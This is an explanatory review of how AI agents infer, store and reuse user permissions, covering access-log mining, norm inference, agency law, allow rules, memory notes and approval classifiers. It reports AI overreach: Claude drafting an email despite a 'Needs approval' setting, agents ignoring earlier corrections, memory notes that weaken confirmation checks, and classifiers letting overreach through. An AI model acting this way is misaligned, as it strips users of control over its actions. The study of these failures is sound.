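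To check the explanations, the researchers had a second language model compare them with the mined rules. Average accuracy ranged from 90% to 99.8% across five sets of rules. In the least accurate set, the explanation wrongly merged two overlapping rules. This test doesn't measure whether the rules are right or whether managers would notice a wrong one. A manager who read that "Ana, Ben and Cho may open records A and B" would have no reason to object, unless the explanation also showed that Cho had opened B only once, in an emergency.

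### Adding restrictions by hand

Another way to limit false grants is to list the things the system must always refuse and apply that list before any learned rule. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested how reliable such lists are, using five public policies that exist both as formal rules and as plain English descriptions. One of the researchers and three Claude models each read the descriptions and wrote down the prohibitions these seemed to contain. The researchers then checked each prohibition against every request that the formal rules allow.

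Of the author's 23 prohibitions based on explicit restrictions, 16 would have blocked something the policy allows. The models' error rates were between 50% and 66%. In E-Document, one sentence allows only the sales department to send, view or search invoices, but a separate rule lets auditors read them. Turning that sentence into a general prohibition would lock the auditors out. Likewise, 97% of all wrongly blocked requests were allowed by a rule other than the one the prohibition came from.

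In the two policies with explicit restrictions, the unchecked lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies allow. Some prohibitions blocked nothing. For example, one applied to registered private recipients, but all 16 private recipients in the data were unregistered.

Checking a list against the full set of formal rules takes less than a second and finds every such conflict. But an organization that mines its policy from logs often does so because it has no reliable formal rules. Checking the list against the log instead would miss legitimate requests that nobody has made yet, and would count Cho's override as a reason to drop a prohibition on opening B.

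### What a longer log cannot settle

An administrator can tell from an access log which permissions people used, but wants to know which ones they need.

| | The person needs the permission | The person does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows use | Ana opens record B for her daily work | Alice still searches her former department's files |
| The log shows no use | An accountant will close the books in December | Alice has forgotten that she can still approve invoices |

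Mining handles Ana's access and Alice's forgotten permission well. It gets the other two cases wrong because it treats Alice's past over-use as a sign of need, and classifies the accountant's permission as excess when it is needed, but only rarely.

A longer log helps the accountant, just as a longer period does when software removes unused permissions. If someone needs a permission once a year on average, at unpredictable times, a one-year log would contain no use of it 37% of the time, and a three-year log only 5% of the time. But a longer log also contains more exceptions. If Cho uses the override once a year, a three-year log would contain about three uses, the same as for the permission someone needs, so a threshold based on frequency would either keep both or remove both.

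Rare permissions can also disappear altogether. To build a set of rules, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati ranked candidates in two common ways and kept only the top ones. Because the policies refuse far more requests than they allow, every rule they kept was a refusal. The researchers point out that people might not notice this failure, since a system that refuses everything can seem cautious.

An administrator needs to know why Cho and the accountant each used their permission to distinguish Cho's override from the accountant's yearly task. *Fact sheet 14*, a piece of Norwegian health-sector guidance, describes a form of access control that requires this information in advance. Staff can open a patient's record only after a decision to provide care to that patient. Cho could then open record B while treating the patient, but having opened it before would not count as a reason to let Cho open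 it again.

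## Does the fact that something is done show that it is allowed?

As with access logs, a record of past behavior can't prove what is allowed, because people do some forbidden things and never do many allowed things. But what they do and avoid can still be evidence, and its strength depends largely on whether someone who disapproved would have noticed and objected.

### Habits and rules

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes conventions from norms. A behavior is normative if people generally encourage it or discourage the alternative, so a convention need not be a norm. For example, a team might hold every meeting at ten but not mind one at eleven. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) similarly separates statistical regularities, which an observer can learn by watching,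 from rules that require or forbid something.

People's reactions help distinguish the two. Tan and Ong gave 200 American adults illustrated stories about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a rule against the act was less likely to exist after the character did it. Their estimates rose again if an onlooker objected and fell if the onlooker said nothing. So ordinary people also take an unchallenged act as a sign that it is allowed. But these participants knew that the onlooker had seen the act, whereas the meeting-notes assistant has no information about whether the user ever opens the sent folder.

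Most rules about files also have a different origin from rules about trays, which are little more than what diners do and how others react. A confidential file has an owner who decides who may see it. Even if every employee forwarded a client's contract and nobody complained, the client would not have agreed to share it.

### What silence is worth

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes how a program can infer rules from what others do. The program starts with a list of candidate rules and assigns each one odds relative to the possibility that there are no rules. Each time it observes how others behave or react, it multiplies a rule's odds by the probability of that observation if the rule existed, divided by its probability if there were no rules.

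Suppose someone does what a candidate rule prohibits, and nobody objects. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices a violation, and *r* the chance that a person who notices it objects. The program multiplies the odds of the prohibition by

1 − *d* × *r*

The method also allows for objections unrelated to any rule, but their probability cancels out when nobody objects.

Suppose the meeting-notes assistant uses this formula to judge whether the user forbids sending notes to the client. It starts at even odds and assumes the user would object to 99% of the forbidden emails they noticed. The table shows the probability the assistant would give to the emails being allowed if the user never objects.

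| Assumed chance that the user notices each email | After 1 email | After 3 emails | After 10 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 66% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cranefield and colleagues used 99% for both chances in their simulations. At that setting, one email without an objection is almost conclusive evidence that such emails are allowed. If the user never looks, even ten such emails provide no evidence.

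The formula also treats each silence as independent, which is unrealistic for a single user. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user checks every sent email and a 50% chance that they check none. The first silence would still raise the probability to 66%, but ten would raise it to only 67%, compared with 99.9% in the table. The later silences add almost nothing because a user who didn't check the first email probably didn't check the others.

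The method also treats what people choose to do as evidence. If a candidate rule exists and people follow it 99% of the time, an act that breaks it should be rare, so seeing one divides the odds that the rule exists by 100, even if nobody else noticed the act. This is reasonable when the observed person knows the rules, as an experienced colleague might. But if the assistant counted its own emails this way, it would be using its guess about the rules as evidence that the guess was right.

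Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents moving through a network of 35 locations. When the agents had a 1% chance of ignoring the rules when choosing a route, the program recognized about 96% of the permitted routes after 20 observations, but only about 65% of the routes it would have taken followed the rules. It wrongly allowed routes far more often than it wrongly refused them, even though it obeyed the most likely candidate rules even if their probability was below 50%.

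### What avoidance is worth

An observer can also learn from what people avoid. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer that something is forbidden if an expert stays away from it even though it would help. Their program needs a description of what the expert wants, which it uses to predict what the expert would do if nothing were forbidden, with better options exponentially more likely. It then looks for the prohibition that rules out the most predicted behavior without ruling out anything the expert did.

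For example, a colleague can share a spreadsheet with a client by attaching it (one minute), sending a link (two minutes) or mailing a printed copy (20 minutes). If each extra minute makes an option about 2.7 times less likely, the program predicts an attachment 73% of the time, a link 27% of the time and a printed copy almost never. The colleague then sends links five times in a row. This would happen about 0.1% of the time if nothing were prohibited, but almost always if attachments were, so the program infers that attachments are prohibited. A prohibition on printed copies would barely change the predictions, so the program wouldn't infer it even if it existed. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, the program missed a real prohibition on a diagonal move because the agents had no reason to make that move anyway.

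The colleague may prefer links because they allow later corrections to the spreadsheet. The program would mistake this preference for a rule, since its description of what the colleague wants includes only speed. Caution can also look like a rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to uncertain outcomes by estimating the expert's risk tolerance along with the constraints.

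The method can also infer too many prohibitions or too few. If the program can choose any combination of prohibitions, the best explanation is always that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple prohibitions one at a time and stopping when another would improve the predictions only slightly. But the program rejects any prohibition that the expert broke even once. If the colleague attached a spreadsheet in an emergency, the program could no longer infer that attachments are forbidden, and an agent that relied on it might start sending them.

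Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied a learner that watches several others and assumes they all know the same rules. In a simulated orchard, three experienced agents followed five rules, and the learner had to identify them from 68 candidates without seeing anyone punished. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had learned were real. For instance, it wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because it had never seen anyone move then. The others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty.

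In another experiment, three learners started without any rules, and each interpreted the others' behavior as if those learners knew the rules. They came to agree on a set of rules that nobody had chosen, many of which served no purpose. The rules were prohibitions and obligations, but agents that treat each other's unchallenged acts as precedents might come to agree on permissions in the same way.

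### Language models as newcomers

Language models can follow many rules they know from training, so researchers test whether they can infer unfamiliar ones. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated cafés and shops where six to ten agents had to obey a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red X marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps, the models had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

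Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, with a success rate of 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 44.0%, but it rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. Human participants reached 88%, though this counts only the best performance on each rule.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from acts that nobody punished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must keep their distance from members of another group. It saw 173 moves that contradicted this without punishment, but revised the hypothesis only after it was penalized itself. A model that learns so little from others' unpunished acts would be slow to infer permissions from them. The researchers didn't measure what models infer from their own unpunished acts, the kind of inference that led the meeting-notes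 assistant to trust its client emails.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem, that models copy too much. A newcomer joined a group of agents discussing exam questions. The agents refused to share their answers unless the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Some agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer was a small model, and another model, in some cases a much stronger one, edited its messages to fit the rule. The better these pairs of models followed the rule, the more they also copied the habits.

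The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest editing model, the newcomer's accuracy and its success in following the rule both fell by more than half. A newcomer that could tell habits from rules would have dropped the sonnets.

In *NormGym*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook a shared but unenforced habit for the rule. The test was easier because the researchers used only eight rules that the model had already mastered. A red X also shows which act broke the rule, while a refusal to share answers leaves the newcomer to guess what was wrong with its message. Objections at work are often as unclear as the refusal. A manager who replies curtly to an email with a spreadsheet attached may object to the attachment, the choice of recipient or the timing.

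### Acts that no rule mentions

However well an agent learns from the past, it will have to consider actions that nobody has allowed, forbidden or done before, so it needs a default. It can assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call natural liberty, or that whatever isn't allowed is forbidden, which they call residual prohibition.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people choose between these defaults based on the kind of rules they learn. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where an older mouse teaches the other mice the only two rules. Half read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns. They rated a visit to the green barn 1.93 on average, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).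 The other half read that mice must not visit those barns, and rated the same visit 5.74 on average.

People whom Nichols and Gaus taught one rule of each kind still tended to presume that other acts were allowed, but less so if the act might cause harm. Stegall and colleagues also told 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. The adults rated a visit to the green barn 4.02 on average, which was not significantly different from the middle of the scale.

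An AI agent receives all three kinds of rules. "Email the notes to her" is an obligation, an allow rule is a permission and "never touch the finance folder" is a prohibition. If the agent reasoned as these participants did, a history of approvals would make it cautious about anything new, but a developer who added a few prohibitions for safety might make it more willing to do everything else.

The participants' reasoning makes sense when a knowledgeable teacher chooses what to mention. If mice could visit every barn, there would be little point in naming two. But in an agent's approval history, the agent chooses the questions and the user only answers them. The user approved an email to the colleague because the assistant asked about the colleague. The client's absence from that approval is only weak evidence that the user would refuse an email to the client, and no evidence that the user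 would agree to one.

With so little evidence, the default should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly sending notes to the client would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt. The assistant should then ask unless it is at least 99% sure that the email is allowed. By the earlier formula, it would be that sure after two emails without an objection if it assumed that the user notices 99% of them, after seven if it assumed 50%, and after 45 if it assumed 10%. If it allowed that the user might never look, it would stay near 67% and keep asking. For a draft that only the user can see, a mistake might be no worse than an unnecessary prompt, and the assistant could reasonably go ahead when it was just over 50% sure.

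### When silence can create authority

The best argument that practice can create authority comes from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Suppose a shop owner watches a manager order stock every month and pays the bills without comment. If the owner could disown an order that sold badly, the manager or the supplier would bear the loss for relying on an arrangement the owner had accepted. There would also be little point in employing a manager who needed explicit permission for every order.

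Courts have long accepted this argument. In *Bronson's Executor v. Chappell*, a 19th-century dispute over payments, the U.S. Supreme Court said that people who let someone else act on claimed authority without objecting are bound as if they had formally granted it. Under jury instructions from the New York State Bar Association (2020), a principal, the person an agent acts for, may likewise show authority by acquiescing in the agent's acts.

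An AI assistant can't acquire legal authority of its own this way. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and an assistant is not legally a person. But a good test of whether an assistant should treat silence as consent is whether silence would count as consent between people under the same conditions.

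The first is knowledge. The New York instructions refer to conduct that the principal "knows or should know" would tell the agent to act. The shop owner sees the orders and pays for them. A user who reads each client email and carries on as before is in a similar position. But many agents work in the background, and a user may see only the finished result. It is less clear whether the user should have known. It may be fair to expect an employer to notice a few letters a week, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Even approving a prompt doesn't prove knowledge, since some users click without reading it.

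The principal also needs a chance to object, in circumstances where silence would be meaningful. *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a 2013 Texas case, quotes the Restatement's rule that silence can count if a reasonable person would have spoken up to stop others drawing a conclusion from it. A user can't stop an email that has already gone out, but can object before the next one. Most people wouldn't expect an assistant to treat their silence as permission, though, so they have little reason to object to something that seems harmless. If the assistant reported each client email and said it would continue unless told otherwise, the user's silence would mean more, provided the user read the report.

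Finally, the new act has to resemble the ones the principal accepted. In *Bronson's Executor*, the Supreme Court held that the circumstances that imply authority also set its limits. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* explains that an agent may still do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, so a mechanic asked to fix the brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a particular socket. But the request wouldn't authorize the mechanic to open a laboratory for new brake technology.

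An agent's authority has to come from something the principal did, including a meaningful silence. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction about when outsiders may assume that someone is an agent, says that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". By the same reasoning, the assistant's email to the client in the second week would not by itself authorize anything in the third. If the user had read that email and did not object, this might authorize sending the client another set of notes, but not the spreadsheet.

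## How do AI agents store earlier approvals and reuse them?

An agent can store a past decision as an allow rule, a policy learned from recorded runs, a note in its memory or a guideline learned from the user's feedback. It can also have a model predict what the user would decide, as Claude Code's classifier and Wu and colleagues' permission predictor do. Users can read and delete an allow rule, though some products save a rule much broader than the action the user approved. Notes in memory are harder to control, because the agent chooses what to write and may record a single approval as a general habit.

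### From a click to a stored rule

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the project's tests with `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission prompt shows the command and lets the programmer allow it once, allow it and stop further prompts for `npm test *`, switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the programmer chooses to stop the prompts, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a settings file for that repository, and the rule applies to all later sessions there. Approvals to edit files, however, end with the session.

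When the agent next proposes a command, Claude Code compares the command's text with the stored rules. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` alone or with any options. Claude Code also ignores some additions, such as a time limit in front of the command. If the agent joins several commands, each one needs its own permission, so a rule for the tests doesn't let it add a command that deletes files. Claude Code checks rules that refuse an action first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the action, so a broad refusal overrides a narrower allow rule.

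The program that runs the agent, not the model, does this matching. Telling the model "you may always run the tests" can influence what it tries, but doesn't create a rule. Each rule saved from a permission prompt comes from a human decision, and using the rule doesn't create another, so the hundredth test run relies on the same approval as the second.

The actions a rule permits can change while its text stays the same. A rule allowing `npm test` lets the agent run whatever tests the project contains at that moment, and the agent may have just rewritten them. Rules for programs that run other programs are broader still. `devbox run *` allows any command the agent puts after `devbox run`, including one that deletes files. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each command run this way.

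### How much a rule covers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, compared how eight coding agents store approvals. They read each product's source code, then changed one detail of an approved action at a time to see whether the product would ask again. Four of the agents, all in versions released in September 2026, save allow rules. Suppose a user gives lasting approval to `python3 runner.py --quick`, which runs a script:

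| Agent | What the rule keeps | What can then run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The first word of the command | Any command that starts with `python3` |
| Codex | The start of the command line | Any command that starts with `python3 runner.py` |
| OpenCode | The exact command | Only `python3 runner.py --quick` |

Codex's rule can also be as short as `python3`, in which case it is as broad as Gemini CLI's. All four agents keep their rules for later sessions. Codex applies them in every project on the computer, while OpenCode applies them only in the project where the user gave the approval. Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only for the current conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

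Goose asks about a specific action, but it saves only a rule that the shell tool is always allowed, without the command, the project or the reason the user agreed. The product's designers have therefore decided how far one approval extends before the agent does any reasoning. If the meeting-notes assistant stored approvals this way, a lasting approval of the colleague email would also cover the client email and the spreadsheet. If it required an exact match instead, it would have to ask again about next week's notes to the same colleague, because the text would be different.

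A useful rule for the assistant would fix the recipient and leave the text of the notes open. This is difficult when a rule matches only the text of a command. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The rule fails to match a legitimate request if the agent puts an option before the address or uses a short link that redirects to GitHub. Claude Code offers to stop asking for approval only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, but users may still accept a broader rule than they need.

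### Policies learned from trial runs

A system can learn a whole policy from a trial period instead of collecting approvals one at a time. In *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), users give an agent ordinary tasks while a monitor records its tool calls. The system then works out the order in which the agent may call its tools and the inputs each tool may receive.

To find the allowed order, the system draws a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the agent used the second right after the first in at least one trial run. One research agent listed the files in a folder, read some of them and then searched the web, so starting with a web search would violate its policy. To limit inputs, the system groups similar ones and uses a language model to write patterns that cover each group. It also records ranges for properties such as input length and time of day. The research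 agent could read files only between 07:33 and 20:25. If a tool call breaks the policy, the system interrupts the agent and can shut it down.

Abaev and colleagues tried this on a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 trial runs for each. They then tested the policies on 80 legitimate tasks and 20 misleading ones. The system missed two of the misleading tasks and wrongly refused 10% of the legitimate ones. Some of the misleading tasks were easy to spot, such as one with two @ signs in an email address, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would catch plausible overreach, such as sending meeting notes to a client.

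The learned limits can also be looser than they seem. With only ten trial runs, the pattern for one tool accepted any text, though sixty runs produced a narrower one. Abaev and colleagues describe one pattern as limiting the research agent to text files in two folders, but one of its alternatives matches any file path without spaces, so the agent could read text files in other folders too.

The researchers assume that nothing misleading happens during the trial. If the agent does overreach, the policy will allow the same behavior later, because a single run can add an arrow to the graph. They suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Leaving out rare inputs would remove an isolated mistake but not a repeated one. At 43%, the lowest overreach rate in Cao and colleagues' stress test, about 26 of 60 trial runs would contain overreach, and if many of them used the same shortcut,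 it would look like normal work. As with access logs, the filter could also remove rare but legitimate tasks.

AgentGuardian's policy is a fixed baseline until someone updates it. The system allows periodic updates with new inputs and tool sequences. If these came from the agent's own later runs, the baseline would change with the agent's behavior.

### Notes in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so users don't have to explain the same project every week. After the colleague email, the meeting-notes assistant might write, "The user is happy for notes to go to people involved in the project." In later sessions it would read that sentence, but might not see the question the user answered.

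No separate program matches such a note against a proposed action, as one does for an allow rule. The note is part of the model's input, and its effect depends on how much weight the model gives it. This also makes notes unreliable as restrictions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents violate a user's earlier corrections most of the time, even after retrieving them from memory.

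Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 72 dealt with authority, which they define as what permits a stored item to influence an action, while 269 dealt with retrieving information, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back changes. They call these counts scoping estimates, not a census, and because they deliberately searched for work on authority and rollback, the true share of work on those topics may be even smaller. They found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them dynamically, let them expire or check whether they were still valid when the agent used them.

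Deleting one note may not revoke a permission stored in memory, because the agent may already have copied it into a summary or built it into a procedure that it reuses. Summaries also tend to omit where each statement came from. If a summary includes "meeting notes go to the client", the assistant may be unable to tell whether the user asked for this or it started doing so on its own. Its own past actions could then become part of what it treats as normal without anyone noticing.

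In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations leave risky notes in an assistant's memory. They ran OpenClaw, an assistant that keeps its memory in text files, on four models, with 70 everyday conversations per model and no attacker involved. They then checked the memory files for changes that weakened confirmation requirements, expanded tool use or let the agent skip safety checks.

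They rated each changed file from 0 to 3 on these three problems, averaged the ratings and multiplied the result by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the file's importance. They added up the results for all files to score each conversation. The average score ranged from 3.90 to 6.66, depending on the model. For comparison, the worst possible changes to the main memory file alone would score 9. Most of the risky changes were in that file and in a folder of short-term notes.

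This shows that routine use can leave such notes, but not how often. A language model wrote the conversations around chosen patterns, including the gradual weakening of confirmation requirements. Conversations based on real chat logs scored lower but still led to some risky changes. The scoring also tends to overstate risk. When seven people judged 40 of the changes, it had flagged most of those they considered risky, but also many they considered mild. The scores measure what the assistant wrote in its files, not whether it later acted without asking.

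### Guidelines learned from feedback

An agent can also adjust how often it asks for approval based on a user's earlier responses, as the coding agent Hedwig does (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026). Hedwig first checks a proposed action against hard constraints, such as a ban on changing a certain folder. It then uses a formula to score the action on 13 features, including its size, the number of earlier approvals and denials, and the model's confidence. Each decision by the developer adjusts the formula's weights. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, while three denials make it check similar changes more closely. Hedwig also saves corrections as short notes that the model reads when they are relevant.

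In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead without a prompt. One that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect afterward. The developer gets a prompt only if the score is below 0.20. Once Hedwig stops prompting the developer about a file, it records fewer new decisions about that file, so it may be slow to adjust if the developer becomes more cautious.

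Hedwig also treats a developer's approval of at least 90% of its actions as a sign that they want fewer check-ins, and then stops asking them to review low-risk plans. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts, so as a group they would meet this threshold whether or not they read what they approve.

Developers can view these preferences and revoke one without erasing the rest. If they revoke trust in changes to an API, the interface through which other programs use the code, Hedwig asks about every such change, even if they approved similar ones before. The weights are harder to interpret. In one illustration, an imaginary cautious developer refused risky types of change, yet the weight on those changes moved in the direction the researchers define as favoring automatic approval. Other weights may have compensated, but a developer who checked that weight would be misled.

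Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with artificial histories instead of real users. In two small tasks with 11 changes in total, it asked six times after a cautious history and four times after a permissive one. A language model judged that the cautious developer needed four of those prompts and the permissive developer none. Claude Code, which had the cautious preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four, not counting its built-in permission prompts. Each result comes from a single run. The tests show that Hedwig responds to a developer's history, but not whether it asks real developers at the right times.

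### Whether users can change their minds

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let each user have different permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals update their policies whenever a user allows or refuses an action, but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. A user who approved the email to a colleague for a reason specific to that week could not correct what such a system learned from the approval.

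The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most let users change permissions over time, which few of the proposals did. But in chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve one in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT controls a remote browser. The researchers found no permissions to set in that mode, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Codex had an automatic reviewer, off by default, which users could turn on only for all tools at once.

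Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer. Once the researchers had given it access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access within the app. A new session started without access to the folder, but an old session still had access when they reopened it. To remove the access for good, a user would have to change the operating system's settings, where possible, or uninstall the app.

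The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each type of action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though email drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

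A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of how the software works, but the log shows that the request skipped approval. The harm was small because the researchers had asked for an email and a draft can be deleted before anyone receives it. But asking for an email doesn't cancel an earlier choice to approve each draft. Michael and Roesner point out that users could stop these automatic approvals only by blocking the tool entirely, so no setting guaranteed that a user could approve every draft.

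## How accurately can a model judge what a user has permitted?

A model that decides for a user can make a false grant, which allows an action the user would have refused, or a false refusal, which blocks one the user would have allowed. A research system that predicts people's answers from their earlier ones granted 15.2% of the requests those people had refused. In the first results Anthropic published, Claude Code's classifier, which judges whether the user's words authorize an action, allowed 17% of real cases of overreach. When requests didn't state their limits, classifiers of this kind allowed more than half of the actions they should have blocked.

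### Learning from a user's earlier answers

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's choices about sharing data are predictable. The study recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. The questions covered eight areas of life, including health, finance, entertainment and work. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

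The researchers then built a predictor that combines the user's own history with the choices of similar users. It compares users through collaborative filtering, a technique used in many shopping and film recommendations. This technique links users to the requests they allowed or refused, and uses these links to estimate how likely a user is to allow a request that others have answered. If most people who share their calendar but not their bank details also withhold their passport number, it predicts that a new user with the same pattern will withhold it too.

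OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, makes the final prediction. It uses the user's earlier decisions, their age range, education and gender, what they said about privacy and AI, and the highest-confidence predictions from collaborative filtering. Results got worse when the researchers also included the lower-confidence predictions.

Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on questions it had not seen that user answer, and it was right 85.1% of the time. But people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that granted everything would have been right 69% of the time. It would also have granted every request that people refused, so wrong grants and wrong refusals need separate rates. Wu and colleagues treat a granted permission as a positive result, so their "false positives" are requests the predictor granted but the user refused.

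| Questions in the user's history | False grants | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 to 8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 to 12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4 to 16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Of the 2,319 requests that people had refused, the predictor wrongly granted about 710 when it knew only the user's background and attitudes, and about 350 when it had the full history. Past decisions therefore help predict what a person will allow. The first few answers mostly reduced false refusals, while false grants fell more slowly. This may be because most answers in a short history are grants, so the model has few refusals to learn from.

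The predictor also gives a confidence score, and an assistant could prompt the user whenever the score is low. With a strict threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4% on the requests that met it, but only 25.9% did. The user would still have to decide the other three quarters. If the predictor had decided those too, it would have been right on about 82% of them.

### What counted as a right answer

Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" as true preferences. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so the test excluded more than half of their answers. In every excluded answer, the participant had asked to be prompted again next time. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure whether the predictor can recognize when someone wants to be asked, which an assistant needs to know before it stops asking.

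The study took about 18 minutes and no real data was at stake, so it also can't show whether people would give the same answers a month later. Some evidence suggests they might not. When the assistant requested only necessary data, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% when it also requested unnecessary data. An agent's mistakes can apparently make people more cautious than their history suggests.

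A correct prediction may also repeat a poor choice. When participants mistakenly thought a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time.

### People whose choices vary

The predictor worked much better for some users than for others. For 37.2% of users, it never granted a request they had refused, but for about half of all users, it granted more than 10% of the requests they had refused. Average accuracy was 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

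For one user, the model was right only 49% of the time. This person was usually willing to share data for smart-home devices, travel and health, but usually refused for social life, finance and shopping. The researchers think that when the model was given many approvals from the first three areas, it predicted approvals in the others too, and that when it was given mostly refusals, it predicted more refusals. Such a person may have a consistent rule, for instance about which companies they trust, that doesn't show in a list of earlier answers.

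Collaborative filtering, which draws on similar users, made correct suggestions 89.5% of the time for the people the predictor served worst, compared with 99.5% for those it served best. The language model tended to follow the wrong suggestions. The people served worst also had somewhat shorter histories.

Errors also differed by subject, with false grants most common in social life (23.3%) and false refusals most common in finance (28.3%). The predictor refused 87.5% of requests for payment details that people would have allowed. This caution limits the harm from mistakes with sensitive data, but it would also stop an assistant from paying for things the user asked it to buy.

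The meeting-notes assistant would pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Each entry in a user's history lists the request, the type of data, the tool and the decision, but has no separate field for the final recipient. If the user always lets the assistant email notes to colleagues and never to clients, both decisions involve the same data and tool, so the model could distinguish them only by the wording of the request.

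### Judging what an instruction covers

Claude Code's auto mode judges whether the user has authorized an action, usually within one coding session. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the classifier. In the version Anthropic first described, the agent could read files, edit files inside the project and do anything a narrow allow rule permitted, all without a check. Auto mode suspended rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The classifier judged all other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

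The classifier works in two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation because that job may belong to someone else.

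Anthropic tested this design on three sets of actions. It counts a blocked action as a positive, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' convention, so its "false negatives" are false grants and its "false positives" are false refusals.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | False grants | 6.6% | 17% |
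| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False grants | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of blocked actions in ordinary work from about 850 to 40, but it let through about nine real cases of overreach, up from three or four. With only 52 cases, the true share of overreach that gets through could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

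The false refusals do little damage. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

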